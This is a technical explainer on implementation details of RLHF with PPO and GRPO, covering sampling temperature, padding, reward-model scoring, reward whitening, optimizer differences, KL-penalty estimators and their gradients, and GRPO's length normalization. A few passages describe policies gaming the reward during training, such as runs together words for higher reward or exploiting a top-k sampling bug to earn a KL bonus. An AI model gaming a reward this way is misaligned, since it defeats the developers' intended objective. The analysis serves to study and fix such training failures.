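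Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reimplementation of the code from OpenAI's 2019 RLHF study. The reimplementation matched OpenAI's learning curves almost exactly on two tasks, in which a model continues a text in a positive or a descriptive style. The post does not try to fully reproduce the summarization results, because training was slow and brittle.

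In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced a 2020 OpenAI study that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds per size and a single learning rate. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released.

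Two of the 1B runs earned higher rewards but won less than 20% of comparisons, and their policies had learned to run words together without spaces. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones, so the reward model is a more likely cause of these failures than the PPO code.

The two projects list far more details than they tested. They measured the effects of reward whitening, the choice of optimizer and which side the code pads text on, and they tried one temperature setting informally. Their advice on the other details relies on reasoning about the code. That code is still influential. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation says that the PPO in TRL, its training library, is based on the 2024 study, although TRL now classes this trainer as experimental. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that open-source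 RLHF tools vary widely in their implementation details.

### Sampling the response

The policy network produces a number called a logit for each possible next token. The sampler divides the logits by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. The training code has to divide by the same temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.7, the sampler picks the first token 80.7% of the time, but training code that omits the temperature calculates a probability of 73.1%.

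This means a baseline can bias the gradient, because ∇ log π no longer averages to zero over the sampled tokens. If both tokens had an advantage of +1, the average push on the first token's logit would be 0.807 − 0.731 = 0.076 instead of zero. Training would change the policy even though neither token was better than the other. In an informal test without the temperature scaling, Hugging Face found that the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. The post gives no figures for this test.

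Checking that the importance ratio starts at 1 won't catch this error if the same faulty function computes both probabilities. It does catch dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network on each pass. With dropout on, the same weights could give a token a log-probability of −1.0 on one pass and −1.3 on the next. The ratio would then be 0.74 before any update, which is below PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8, so clipping would discard the sample if its advantage were negative. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable, because two identical models would appear to differ. Both reproductions turn dropout off, as OpenAI did, but neither reports a run with it on.

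### Padding and the end of the text

The code adds padding tokens to shorter texts so that texts of different lengths fit into one array. A mask keeps the network from processing the padding as part of the text. The code must also skip padding when it numbers the positions, or the network will treat the first real word as if it came from the middle of a text. Hugging Face shows how to correct the numbering by hand when computing probabilities, but warns against doing so during generation, because the software has already corrected it. Generation collapsed when the programmers supplied the position numbers a second time.

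With correct masks, padding on the left or the right makes little difference. Huang and colleagues found that switching sides changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

The choice of padding token can matter much more. Some language models have no padding token, so programmers often reuse the end-of-text token. Supervised training code leaves padding out of the loss, so it then also leaves out the real end of each text, and the model may never learn to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate padding token. Their models reliably learned to end their summaries, but Huang and colleagues don't report a comparison with models trained using a shared token.

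A 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends reusing the end-of-text token as the padding token when generating text, where there is no loss to corrupt. This should be safe if the rest of the program identifies padding by its position instead of by the token itself.

### Reading the score

A reward model produces a number at every position, but the training loss in the 2024 study used only the number at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues print the numbers for a summary that ends with the words "leave me alone?":

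| Position | Reward model's output |
|---|---|
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| end of text | 0.65 |

Only the 0.65 is a valid score. Outputs at other positions were almost always negative, with some below −7 in this example.

The code finds the end of a response by looking for the first padding token and going back one position. If padding and end-of-text are the same token, the search stops at the end-of-text token and goes back to the question mark, so it returns 0.24. Another mistake is to start the search at the beginning of the prompt. Prompts are padded on the left, so the search finds position 0 and goes back to −1, which Python treats as the last position in the array. That position may hold padding. In either case the program runs without an error, and the policy trains on a number that the reward model was never trained to make meaningful.

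The two reproductions disagree about the position used in OpenAI's 2020 code. The 2023 post puts it just before the end-of-text token, and the 2024 study puts it at that token. Either position could work if the reward model's training code and the PPO code used the same one.

### Zero points and unfinished responses

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss, so the model's zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI's 2020 pipeline shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. The 2019 code shifted and scaled them so that the scores of the original language model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The shift is harmless only if it applies to every response, but some responses receive a fixed score instead.

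A response without an end-of-text token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues assign it −1, and they suspect that OpenAI's 2020 code did the same. OpenAI's 2019 code gave −1 to any response without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens. The effect of this −1 depends on where zero falls in the range of scores. If finished responses typically score 5, an unfinished one scores 6 points lower, but if they typically score −5, it scores 4 points higher.

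Even with a correct zero point, the −1 given to an unfinished summary can be higher than the score of a weak finished one. In one of the published samples, the 1B model's summary before reinforcement learning scored −3.4, so the model would have gained 2.4 points by not finishing it.

TRL subtracts a penalty from an unfinished response's score instead of replacing the score. With a penalty of 1, a score of −3.4 becomes −4.4. The penalty always lowers the score, but the original score still comes from a position where the reward model had no training. Both the penalty and the setting that cuts each response at its first end-of-text token are off by default. Hugging Face turned both on for its benchmark, where PPO raised a 1B model's preference rate from 33.0% to 64.7%, as judged by GPT-4o mini. A user who keeps the defaults therefore trains with a different objective from the benchmark's.

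### Adding the KL cost and whitening

The code next subtracts a KL penalty from each token's reward. The penalty is β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. In an example from Hugging Face, the differences for three tokens are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, and the response scores 0.4. With the 2019 code's initial β of 0.15, the three rewards should be 0.05, 0.006 and 0.305, for a total of 0.36. The post's formula leaves out the minus sign and gives a total of 0.44. The error is probably only in the text, since the program matched OpenAI's learning curves. A programmer who copied the formula would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

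OpenAI's 2019 code then "whitened" the rewards. It normalized them with their mean m and standard deviation σ, as PPO does with advantages, but added the mean back:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t - m}{\sigma} + m$$

Removing the mean entirely would penalize the policy for every token when the average reward is positive. Adding the mean back reduces this penalty, but a token with a reward of 0 still gets m(1 − 1/σ), which is negative if m is positive and σ is below 1. Suppose a batch holds two responses, of 20 and 40 tokens, that each score 3 at the last token, and the KL penalty is zero. The mean over all 60 tokens is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54.

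| Treatment of rewards | Total, 20 tokens | Total, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| divide by σ only | 5.57 | 5.57 |
| whiten, then add the mean back | 3.86 | 2.14 |
| whiten without adding it back | 1.86 | −1.86 |

The two responses are equally good, but whitening favors the shorter one, even when the mean is added back. If the average reward were negative, the same formula would favor the longer one.

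This could explain what Huang and colleagues found when they trained models with and without whitening. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but summaries of similar length had about the same win rate with or without it. Huang and colleagues don't offer a cause. The win rate may also have fallen partly because the judge, GPT-3.5, tended to prefer longer summaries. Whitening is now off by default in TRL and in Swift, another open-source training library.

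The code then computes advantages with GAE. The training library verl, which adapted this step from TRL, masks out every token after the end of the text. Both the 2024 study and Swift initialize the value function from the reward model. Yuan and colleagues later identified this initialization as one cause of PPO's collapse on long reasoning. The summaries here were much shorter, with at most 53 tokens.

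### The same optimizer in two libraries

Even with matching rewards and advantages, the reproduction of the 2019 code initially made larger updates than the original. This happened because PyTorch implements Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into parameter changes, differently from TensorFlow, which OpenAI used. Adam divides a running average of each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. Both running averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for being too small early in training. PyTorch adds ε after correcting the size estimate, while TensorFlow adds it before.

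With Adam's usual settings, TensorFlow's ε has the same effect at the first step as an ε about 32 times larger in PyTorch. If the gradient and ε are both 0.00001, PyTorch changes the parameter by 0.5 times the learning rate, while TensorFlow changes it by 0.03 times the learning rate. The difference fades over the first few thousand steps.

Hugging Face measured the effect by replaying the queries, responses and rewards recorded from OpenAI's program. After two epochs of training, the policies had changed by these amounts:

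| Measure | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the previous policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| largest importance ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| smallest importance ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Rewriting the formula removed almost all the difference. In full training runs, the two versions performed about equally well with the small GPT-2 model, but with GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused larger spikes in the divergence from the reference model. The divergence reached 17.5 in one run on the sentiment task. TRL now keeps PyTorch's much smaller default ε, which allows even larger steps for very small gradients.

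### When the logs show a negative KL

A KL divergence can't be negative, but the estimate in a training log can be. The program averages log(π/π_ref) over the tokens it has sampled, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that this estimate assumes samples from the current policy. A single response can give a negative value by chance. An average that stays negative over many large batches suggests that the tokens came from some other distribution q. The expected reading is then

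$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

If q equals π, the last term is zero and the reading is correct on average. The reading is negative when q is closer to the reference model than to π, the policy the samples are supposed to come from.

One cause is top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the sampler uses only the top two:

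| Token | Reference model | Policy | log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.105 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.105 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.19 | +0.642 |

The true divergence is 0.037. Because the sampler never chooses C, every sampled token gives −0.105. The training code subtracts β times this value, so with a β of 0.05, a response of 50 such tokens gets a bonus of 0.26. The policy can get this bonus without improving the text, by moving probability to tokens that the sampler never picks. In a real vocabulary, thousands of excluded tokens can hold far more probability. Hugging Face warns that exploiting this kind of bug can be much easier for a model than learning the intended task.

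A minimum response length has a similar effect, because the sampler blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the policy moves probability to the blocked token, the tokens it can sample become less likely than under the reference model. The *Training FAQ* describes the opposite case, in which the policy makes the end-of-text token very unlikely, but by the same arithmetic this would raise the reading. It recommends turning off the minimum length, top-k sampling and top-p sampling. Readings can also be negative if the training code omits the temperature used in sampling, or if the sampling and training software differ numerically, which a later section covers.

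Another possible cause, according to the 2023 post, is that PyTorch's larger early updates increase the KL penalty so much that the policy learns mainly to reduce it, which pushes the estimate below zero. That could explain a strong pull toward the reference model. It can't by itself explain an average that stays negative, because with correct sampling the expected value is never below zero.

In the 2019 code, a false KL reading also changed β, because a controller lowered β whenever the reading was below its target of 6. With 512 responses per batch, a persistently negative reading would cut β by about 1% per batch, to 36% of its original value after 100 batches. This would weaken the penalty while the policy was drifting. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty, and TRL has deleted its controller. verl still offers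 one.

A positive estimate doesn't prove that the sampling is correct, because a mismatch can also push it up. A more direct test is to record each token's log-probability in the sampler, after temperature and any top-k filtering, and compare it with the value the trainer computes before the first update.

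## The KL penalty and the gradient it produces

The KL penalty can fail even when sampling is correct and the logged KL is accurate on average, because training uses the gradient of the divergence, and code that estimates the divergence correctly can still compute the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points to this problem in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

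### Three estimates from one sample

The exact divergence is an average over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the responses they sample. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described three estimators in a blog post:

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad k_2=\frac12\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2,\qquad k_3=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

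The average of k1 is the divergence by definition. k3 adds a term that averages to zero under the policy, so its average is the same. k2 is an approximation that works well when the two models are close. Suppose the policy chooses right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the reference model gives each 0.5:

| Estimator | Sample of right | Sample of left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
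| k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 |
| k2 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.0199 |
| k3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.0201 |

A single k1 sample can have the wrong sign and ten times the correct magnitude. k3 is never negative and usually varies less, which helps explain why GRPO uses it. In a simulation with 100 possible outcomes, Tang and Munos found that k2 and k3 were more accurate than k1 with few samples. With many samples, k2 stopped improving because it is slightly biased.

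### Reward or loss

The code can include any of these estimates in either the reward or the loss. Standard RLHF puts the estimate in the reward, where it changes the advantage but isn't differentiated. GRPO puts it in the loss, where it is differentiated with respect to the model's parameters.

In general, neither placement gives the full gradient. The average of an estimator k is the sum of π(y)k(y) over all responses y. Both factors depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

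$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

The loss placement computes only the first term, because the software treats the sampled responses as fixed data and ignores the effect of the parameters on which responses appear. The reward placement computes only the second. The correct gradient of the divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref)∇log π, and the estimators compare with it as follows:

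- **k1** has the derivative ∇log π, which averages to zero. In the reward it gives the correct gradient, and in the loss it gives no penalty on average.
- **k2** has the derivative log(π/π_ref)∇log π, so in the loss it gives the correct gradient, although its value is biased.
- **k3** has the derivative (1 − π_ref/π)∇log π. In the loss, this averages to the gradient of the opposite divergence, from the reference model to the policy.

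Most researchers call the intended divergence, KL(policy, reference), the reverse KL, and the opposite one the forward KL. Tang and Munos swap the two names.

Putting k1 in the loss with coefficient β has the same effect as subtracting β from the advantage of every sampled token. The subtraction's effect on the gradient averages to zero, but it adds noise to each batch. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 1, no response would have a positive advantage after the subtraction, so each update could only make the sampled tokens less likely.

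When k3 is used in the loss, the penalty comes entirely from π_ref/π − 1, the term meant to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant λ leaves the estimator's average unchanged but multiplies the gradient of the loss by λ. Two programs could therefore log the same average divergence while one applies twice the penalty of the other.

### Two outcomes and one parameter

Let p be the policy's probability of right, q the reference model's, and θ the policy's only parameter, the logit of p, which is log(p/(1 − p)). The correct gradient with respect to θ is

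$$p(1-p)\left(\text{logit}\,p-\text{logit}\,q\right)$$

and k3 in the loss gives p − q. k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the forward one. In each row below p is larger than q, so a working penalty should have a positive gradient, which training subtracts to lower p.

| p | q | Correct gradient | k3 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.097 | 0.10 | −0.003 |
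| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.49 | −0.44 |

When the policy and the reference model are close, putting k3 in the loss gives almost the correct gradient. In the second row, the policy often produces an outcome that is very unlikely under the reference model, and k3 in the loss pulls the policy back less than a third as strongly as it should. In the third row, the policy almost never produces one of two outcomes that are equally likely under the reference model, and k3 in the loss pulls it back about eleven times too strongly.

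That strong pull also comes from very few samples. Left has a probability of only 1%, and each sample of it contributes 48.5 to the gradient, while a sample of right contributes 0.005. About half of all batches of 64 samples contain no left.

k3 in the reward has the wrong sign in the first and third rows. With p at 0.99, its value is 0.19 for right and 45 for left. The code subtracts β times these values from the reward, so it punishes the outcome that the policy should choose more often. The penalty then drives the policy further from the reference model.

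The two directions also lead to different final policies. With k3 in the loss, Tang and Munos show that the optimum is not the exponential formula that solves the original problem but

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^*-r(y)}$$

where λ* makes the probabilities sum to 1. If right earns a reward of 1, left earns 0 and the reference model gives each 0.5, the optimal probabilities of right are:

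| β | Intended penalty | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.952 |

At β = 0.1, a policy trained with k3 in the loss should still choose left about once in 21 tries, compared with once in 22,000 under the intended penalty.

Tang and Munos call the GRPO loss a bug, while another paper from about the same time treats the forward KL as one of several designs. GRPO's stated objective contains the divergence of the policy from the reference model, so the loss is an implementation error by that standard, even though the code matches the published estimator.

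### The effect of early tokens on later ones

The divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An early token also affects the divergence at later tokens because it changes the text that comes before them. Suppose the policy and the reference model both give the first token a 50% chance of being A or B, and the divergence between their next-token distributions is 0.5 after A and zero after B. The divergence at the first token is zero, so penalizing each token separately gives that token no gradient. The full gradient of the divergence with respect to A's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so minimizing the divergence makes A less likely.

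The full gradient of the KL penalty multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Putting k1 in the reward produces this sum if the code adds later rewards without discounting. A per-token KL loss omits the log-ratios of later tokens, even with k2.

Researchers disagree on whether the later terms help. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue against them for long reasoning, because they penalize each token for everything generated after it. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO, with its token-by-token penalty, averaged 31.2% over seven test sets, compared with 10.6% for WARP, an earlier method that penalizes whole responses. However, WARP is a complete training method, so other differences from GRPO may contribute to the gap.

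Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, argue for including the later terms, but not in the reward when the algorithm is GRPO. In their mathematics experiments, GRPO with the KL penalty in the reward collapsed for all three models (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters).

GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses are all correct, and KL penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 are subtracted from their rewards. The advantages are then +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. They would be the same if β were ten times smaller, because the division cancels β. The model therefore trains at full strength on such a group to imitate the reference model, however weak the penalty was meant to be. Yao and colleagues explain more generally that the KL penalty changes the group's mean and standard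 deviation and that every token in a response gets the same share of it.

Their alternative computes the GRPO advantage from the checker's reward alone, then subtracts at each token β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. This takes about ten more lines of code. The 30-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.9% of AIME 2024 problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% when trained by GRPO with the penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the penalty in the loss, solving 46.5% compared with 41.1%.

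### Tests on language models

Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They compared how much reward each version gained for a given divergence from the reference model. k1 in the loss was the least efficient at every β, as expected from a penalty that has no effect on average. k3 in the loss and a token-level version of the correct gradient gave almost the same results. Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed too close to the reference model for the direction to matter, which fits the first row of the gradient table.

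They then removed the reward and trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to reduce its divergence from a 70-billion-parameter model. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. A gradient that also included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster than the token-level gradient.

Programmers can test any KL code with the same setup by turning off the reward, starting from a policy that differs from the reference model, and checking that the divergence falls. In Tang and Munos's simulation with 100 outcomes, putting k1 in the loss made the divergence rise.

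Shah and colleagues compared both placements of k1 and k3 in full training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They did not test k2. They used the average of the other responses' rewards as each reward's baseline and omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
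| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | correct minus forward KL | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL | stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the added noise. They suggest that large bias and high variance caused the collapse with k3 in the reward. A more specific cause may be the wrong sign shown in the two-outcome example. A penalty with the wrong sign pushes the policy away from the reference model, and it grows stronger as the policy drifts.

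The two stable versions did not perform equally well. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the correct gradient gives better results both inside and outside the training domain. The improvement was larger outside the domain for Qwen and inside it for Llama.

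The comparison doesn't show how much of the higher score for k1 in the reward comes from the direction of the gradient. Both versions scored higher with a smaller β, and the gradient table shows that the same β can produce penalties of very different strength. k1 in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. Comparing each version at its own best β would help separate the effects of direction and strength.

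Another experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the product rule more directly. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient should be correct even with k3. They trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. All the versions with a correct gradient did better than using k3 only in the loss, and k3 in both places scored highest on the science questions.

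### Why k3 failed in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a response of blank positions and fills them in over several steps. It doesn't produce a probability for each token given the tokens before it, so training code usually uses an estimated lower bound on the log-probability of the whole response. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, compared the three estimators in the loss while training such a model on Sudoku. Learning was stable only with k2. The reward stayed low with k3, while with k1 it rose at first and then collapsed to zero.

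k3 contains the ratio π_ref/π, which the code computes as the exponential of a difference in log-probabilities. An ordinary language model has one small difference per token, but Ou and colleagues used the difference for the whole response, which grows with its length. Suppose a response has 256 tokens and each log-probability is 0.05 lower under the policy than under the reference model:

| Calculation | Penalty before multiplying by β |
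|---|---|
| k3 for each token, then summed | 0.33 |
| k2 for the whole response | 82 |
| k3 for the whole response | 362,000 |

The lower bound is a noisy estimate, and the exponential in k3 magnifies its errors. This explains how k3 in the loss can be stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments but fail here. The collapse with k1 is consistent with its expected gradient being zero, although with the lower bound this is only approximately true.

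The paper's main text gives k3 correctly, but its appendix inverts the ratio. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the appendix version averages 0.060 instead of 0.020.

### Stale samples and corrected estimators

The calculations so far assume that the samples come from the current policy, but GRPO may take several gradient steps on one batch, and asynchronous systems train on responses from even older policies. When the penalty is part of the reward, the importance ratio corrects for this by multiplying the penalty along with the rest of the advantage. Yao and colleagues point out that GRPO's separate KL term has no such correction.

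Stale samples make k1 in the loss harmful. In the two-outcome case, its expected gradient is p_old − p, where p is the current probability of right and p_old is its value when the program drew the samples. If p has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, the gradient is −0.1 and the next step raises p further, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward became even less stable when the program split each batch into several updates.

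A correction for k3 is to multiply it by the importance ratio ρ = π/π_old and differentiate the product. The ratio corrects for the old samples, and its derivative supplies the missing term of the product rule. The terms containing π_ref/π cancel, so the gradient from one sample is

$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3)=\rho\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi$$

In the example with p = 0.99 and fresh samples, a sample of left now contributes 3.9 instead of 48.5. DeepSeek used this correction in its language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

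The correction depends on whether the software differentiates ρ. If programmers treat ρ as a constant, as they often do with importance ratios, the loss corrects for stale samples but still penalizes the forward KL. Both versions print identical values, so you can't tell from the log which one is running. Zhang and Ba avoid the confusion by using a constant ratio to correct for stale samples and a second factor that always equals 1 but whose derivative restores the intended direction.

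The training library verl offers a "straight-through" variant, which reports the value of one estimator and uses the gradient of another:

$$k_2-\text{stop}(k_2)+\text{stop}(k_3)$$

"Stop" tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant. The two k2 terms cancel in the value, which leaves k3, but only the first k2 term has a gradient. With fresh samples, this gradient is the same as the one from DeepSeek's correction. The expression contains no importance ratio, so it doesn't correct for stale samples. Both methods work token by token and omit each token's effect on later tokens.

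Users who want that effect can put k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues list the settings for three libraries, and in each the user has to set both the estimator and the placement correctly. In verl, k1 is called "kl", and a separate setting moves the penalty into the reward.

Zhang and Ba also reduce the need for sampling by computing the divergence exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimating the rest from one additional sample. A straightforward implementation has a biased gradient that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others. They derived a correction, but on the search task the reverse KL averaged 36.4% with the correction and 42.5% without it. The bias made the policy's choices more varied, which apparently helped.

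This result counts against Shah and colleagues' recommendation to use unbiased gradients by default, at least for this task. The better KL direction also varies between studies. Without the extra bias, Zhang and Ba got better results from the forward KL, at 42.3%. Yao and colleagues found that the reverse KL worked better for mathematics when they tested their smallest model.

### Keeping or dropping the penalty

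Some developers avoid these problems by removing the penalty. DAPO argues that this lets the model explore more and saves the memory needed for the reference model. The training library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss entirely.

The penalty is also less necessary in RLVR than in RLHF. A learned reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, so the policy has to stay close to that data. An answer checker doesn't have this weakness, although it can make other errors. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did best.

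Zhang and Ba reply that they needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit in asynchronous training on Countdown, a number puzzle, with policies 5, 10 or 20 updates out of date. Training could become unstable without a penalty, but using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it with a β of only 0.005.

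The results of Yao and colleagues show how much the answer can depend on the model. These are the percentages of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts:

| Model and method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, no penalty | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 |
| 4 billion, KL in the loss | 91.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 30 billion, no penalty | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 |
| 30 billion, KL in the loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 |

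The penalty in the loss raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on all six tests and lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's on all six. The study's version with the later terms did help the larger model, which scored higher on every test than it did when trained without a penalty. Someone who tested only GRPO's usual loss on the larger model would have concluded that KL penalties are harmful.

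A compromise is to keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. If the code replaces the reference with the current policy each time training reaches its optimum, k rounds lead to the same optimum as one round with β/k. In the two-outcome example with β = 1, the probability of right is 0.731 after the first round, 0.881 after the second and 0.953 after the third.

By this argument, resets should be no better than a smaller β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that both reached the same reward model score, but resets produced a significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes the difference to the path training takes, because the formula describes only the final target.

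Zhang and Ba use a running average of the policy's past parameters as the reference, so the reference moves gradually. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests from 50.3% to 52.8%, and GRPO's average on the search task from 31.2% to 34.8%.

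## Two divisions in GRPO

GRPO's original formula divides each response's loss by the response's length and divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both divisions affect training even when there is no KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both bias training and that GRPO works better without them.

### Dividing by length

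GRPO first averages the loss within each response, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by the response's length. In the earlier group with one correct response out of four, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.577. If two of the wrong responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, their tokens get weights of −0.00577 and −0.000577 respectively, before dividing by group size. Training therefore discourages each token in the longer response less.

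The effect is reversed for correct responses. With an advantage of +1.73, each token gets +0.0173 in a 100-token response and +0.00173 in a 1,000-token response, so training encourages the shorter one more.

The effect on whole responses follows from a short calculation. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\hat{A}_i\,\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t}) = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla\log\pi(o_i)$$

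where |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i. Dividing the loss by length has the same effect as dividing the advantage by length. A wrong response then loses less if it is longer, and a correct one gains more if it is shorter.

The group's mean also stops being an unbiased baseline, because after the division the code subtracts μ/|o_i|, which depends on the response's length.

Whether responses get longer or shorter overall depends on the mix of correct and wrong ones. When every response in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, so the pressure toward long wrong answers comes only from questions the model sometimes solves.

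### The derivation of Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues start from the expected reward and derive its gradient with the group's mean reward as the baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}(r_i-\mu)\,\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})\right]$$

Neither the length nor the standard deviation appears as a divisor. Liu and colleagues show that including the response's own reward in μ changes only the scale, even though a baseline should not depend on the response. Multiplying r_i − μ by G/(G − 1) gives the response's reward minus the average reward of the others. With one correct response out of four, the correct one gets 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 and each wrong one gets −0.25 × 4/3 = −1/3. The factor is the same for every response, so the learning rate can absorb it.

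The corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses r_i − μ as the advantage. It adds up the token losses and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model can generate.

Liu and colleagues also read five open-source PPO implementations for language models: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They report that all five divided the loss by response length, and that this practice is older than GRPO. They suspect it came from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging the loss over a block divides it by a constant. In reinforcement learning, responses differ in length, so the same averaging introduces a bias.

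### What Dr. GRPO changed in training

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions from MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses got longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. GRPO also produced the extra growth in length on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

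DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, wrote longer and longer responses during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for part of the growth.

Their measurements of DeepSeek's models don't show how large that part is. Wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters before reinforcement learning and 8,206 after, while correct answers went from 621 to 4,965. Wrong answers were therefore about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training. A strong length bias should have raised this ratio. But the questions that a model still gets wrong after training are probably harder, and harder questions need longer answers, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable.

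The comparison with GRPO also can't show how much each division contributed to the longer responses, because Dr. GRPO removes both at once.

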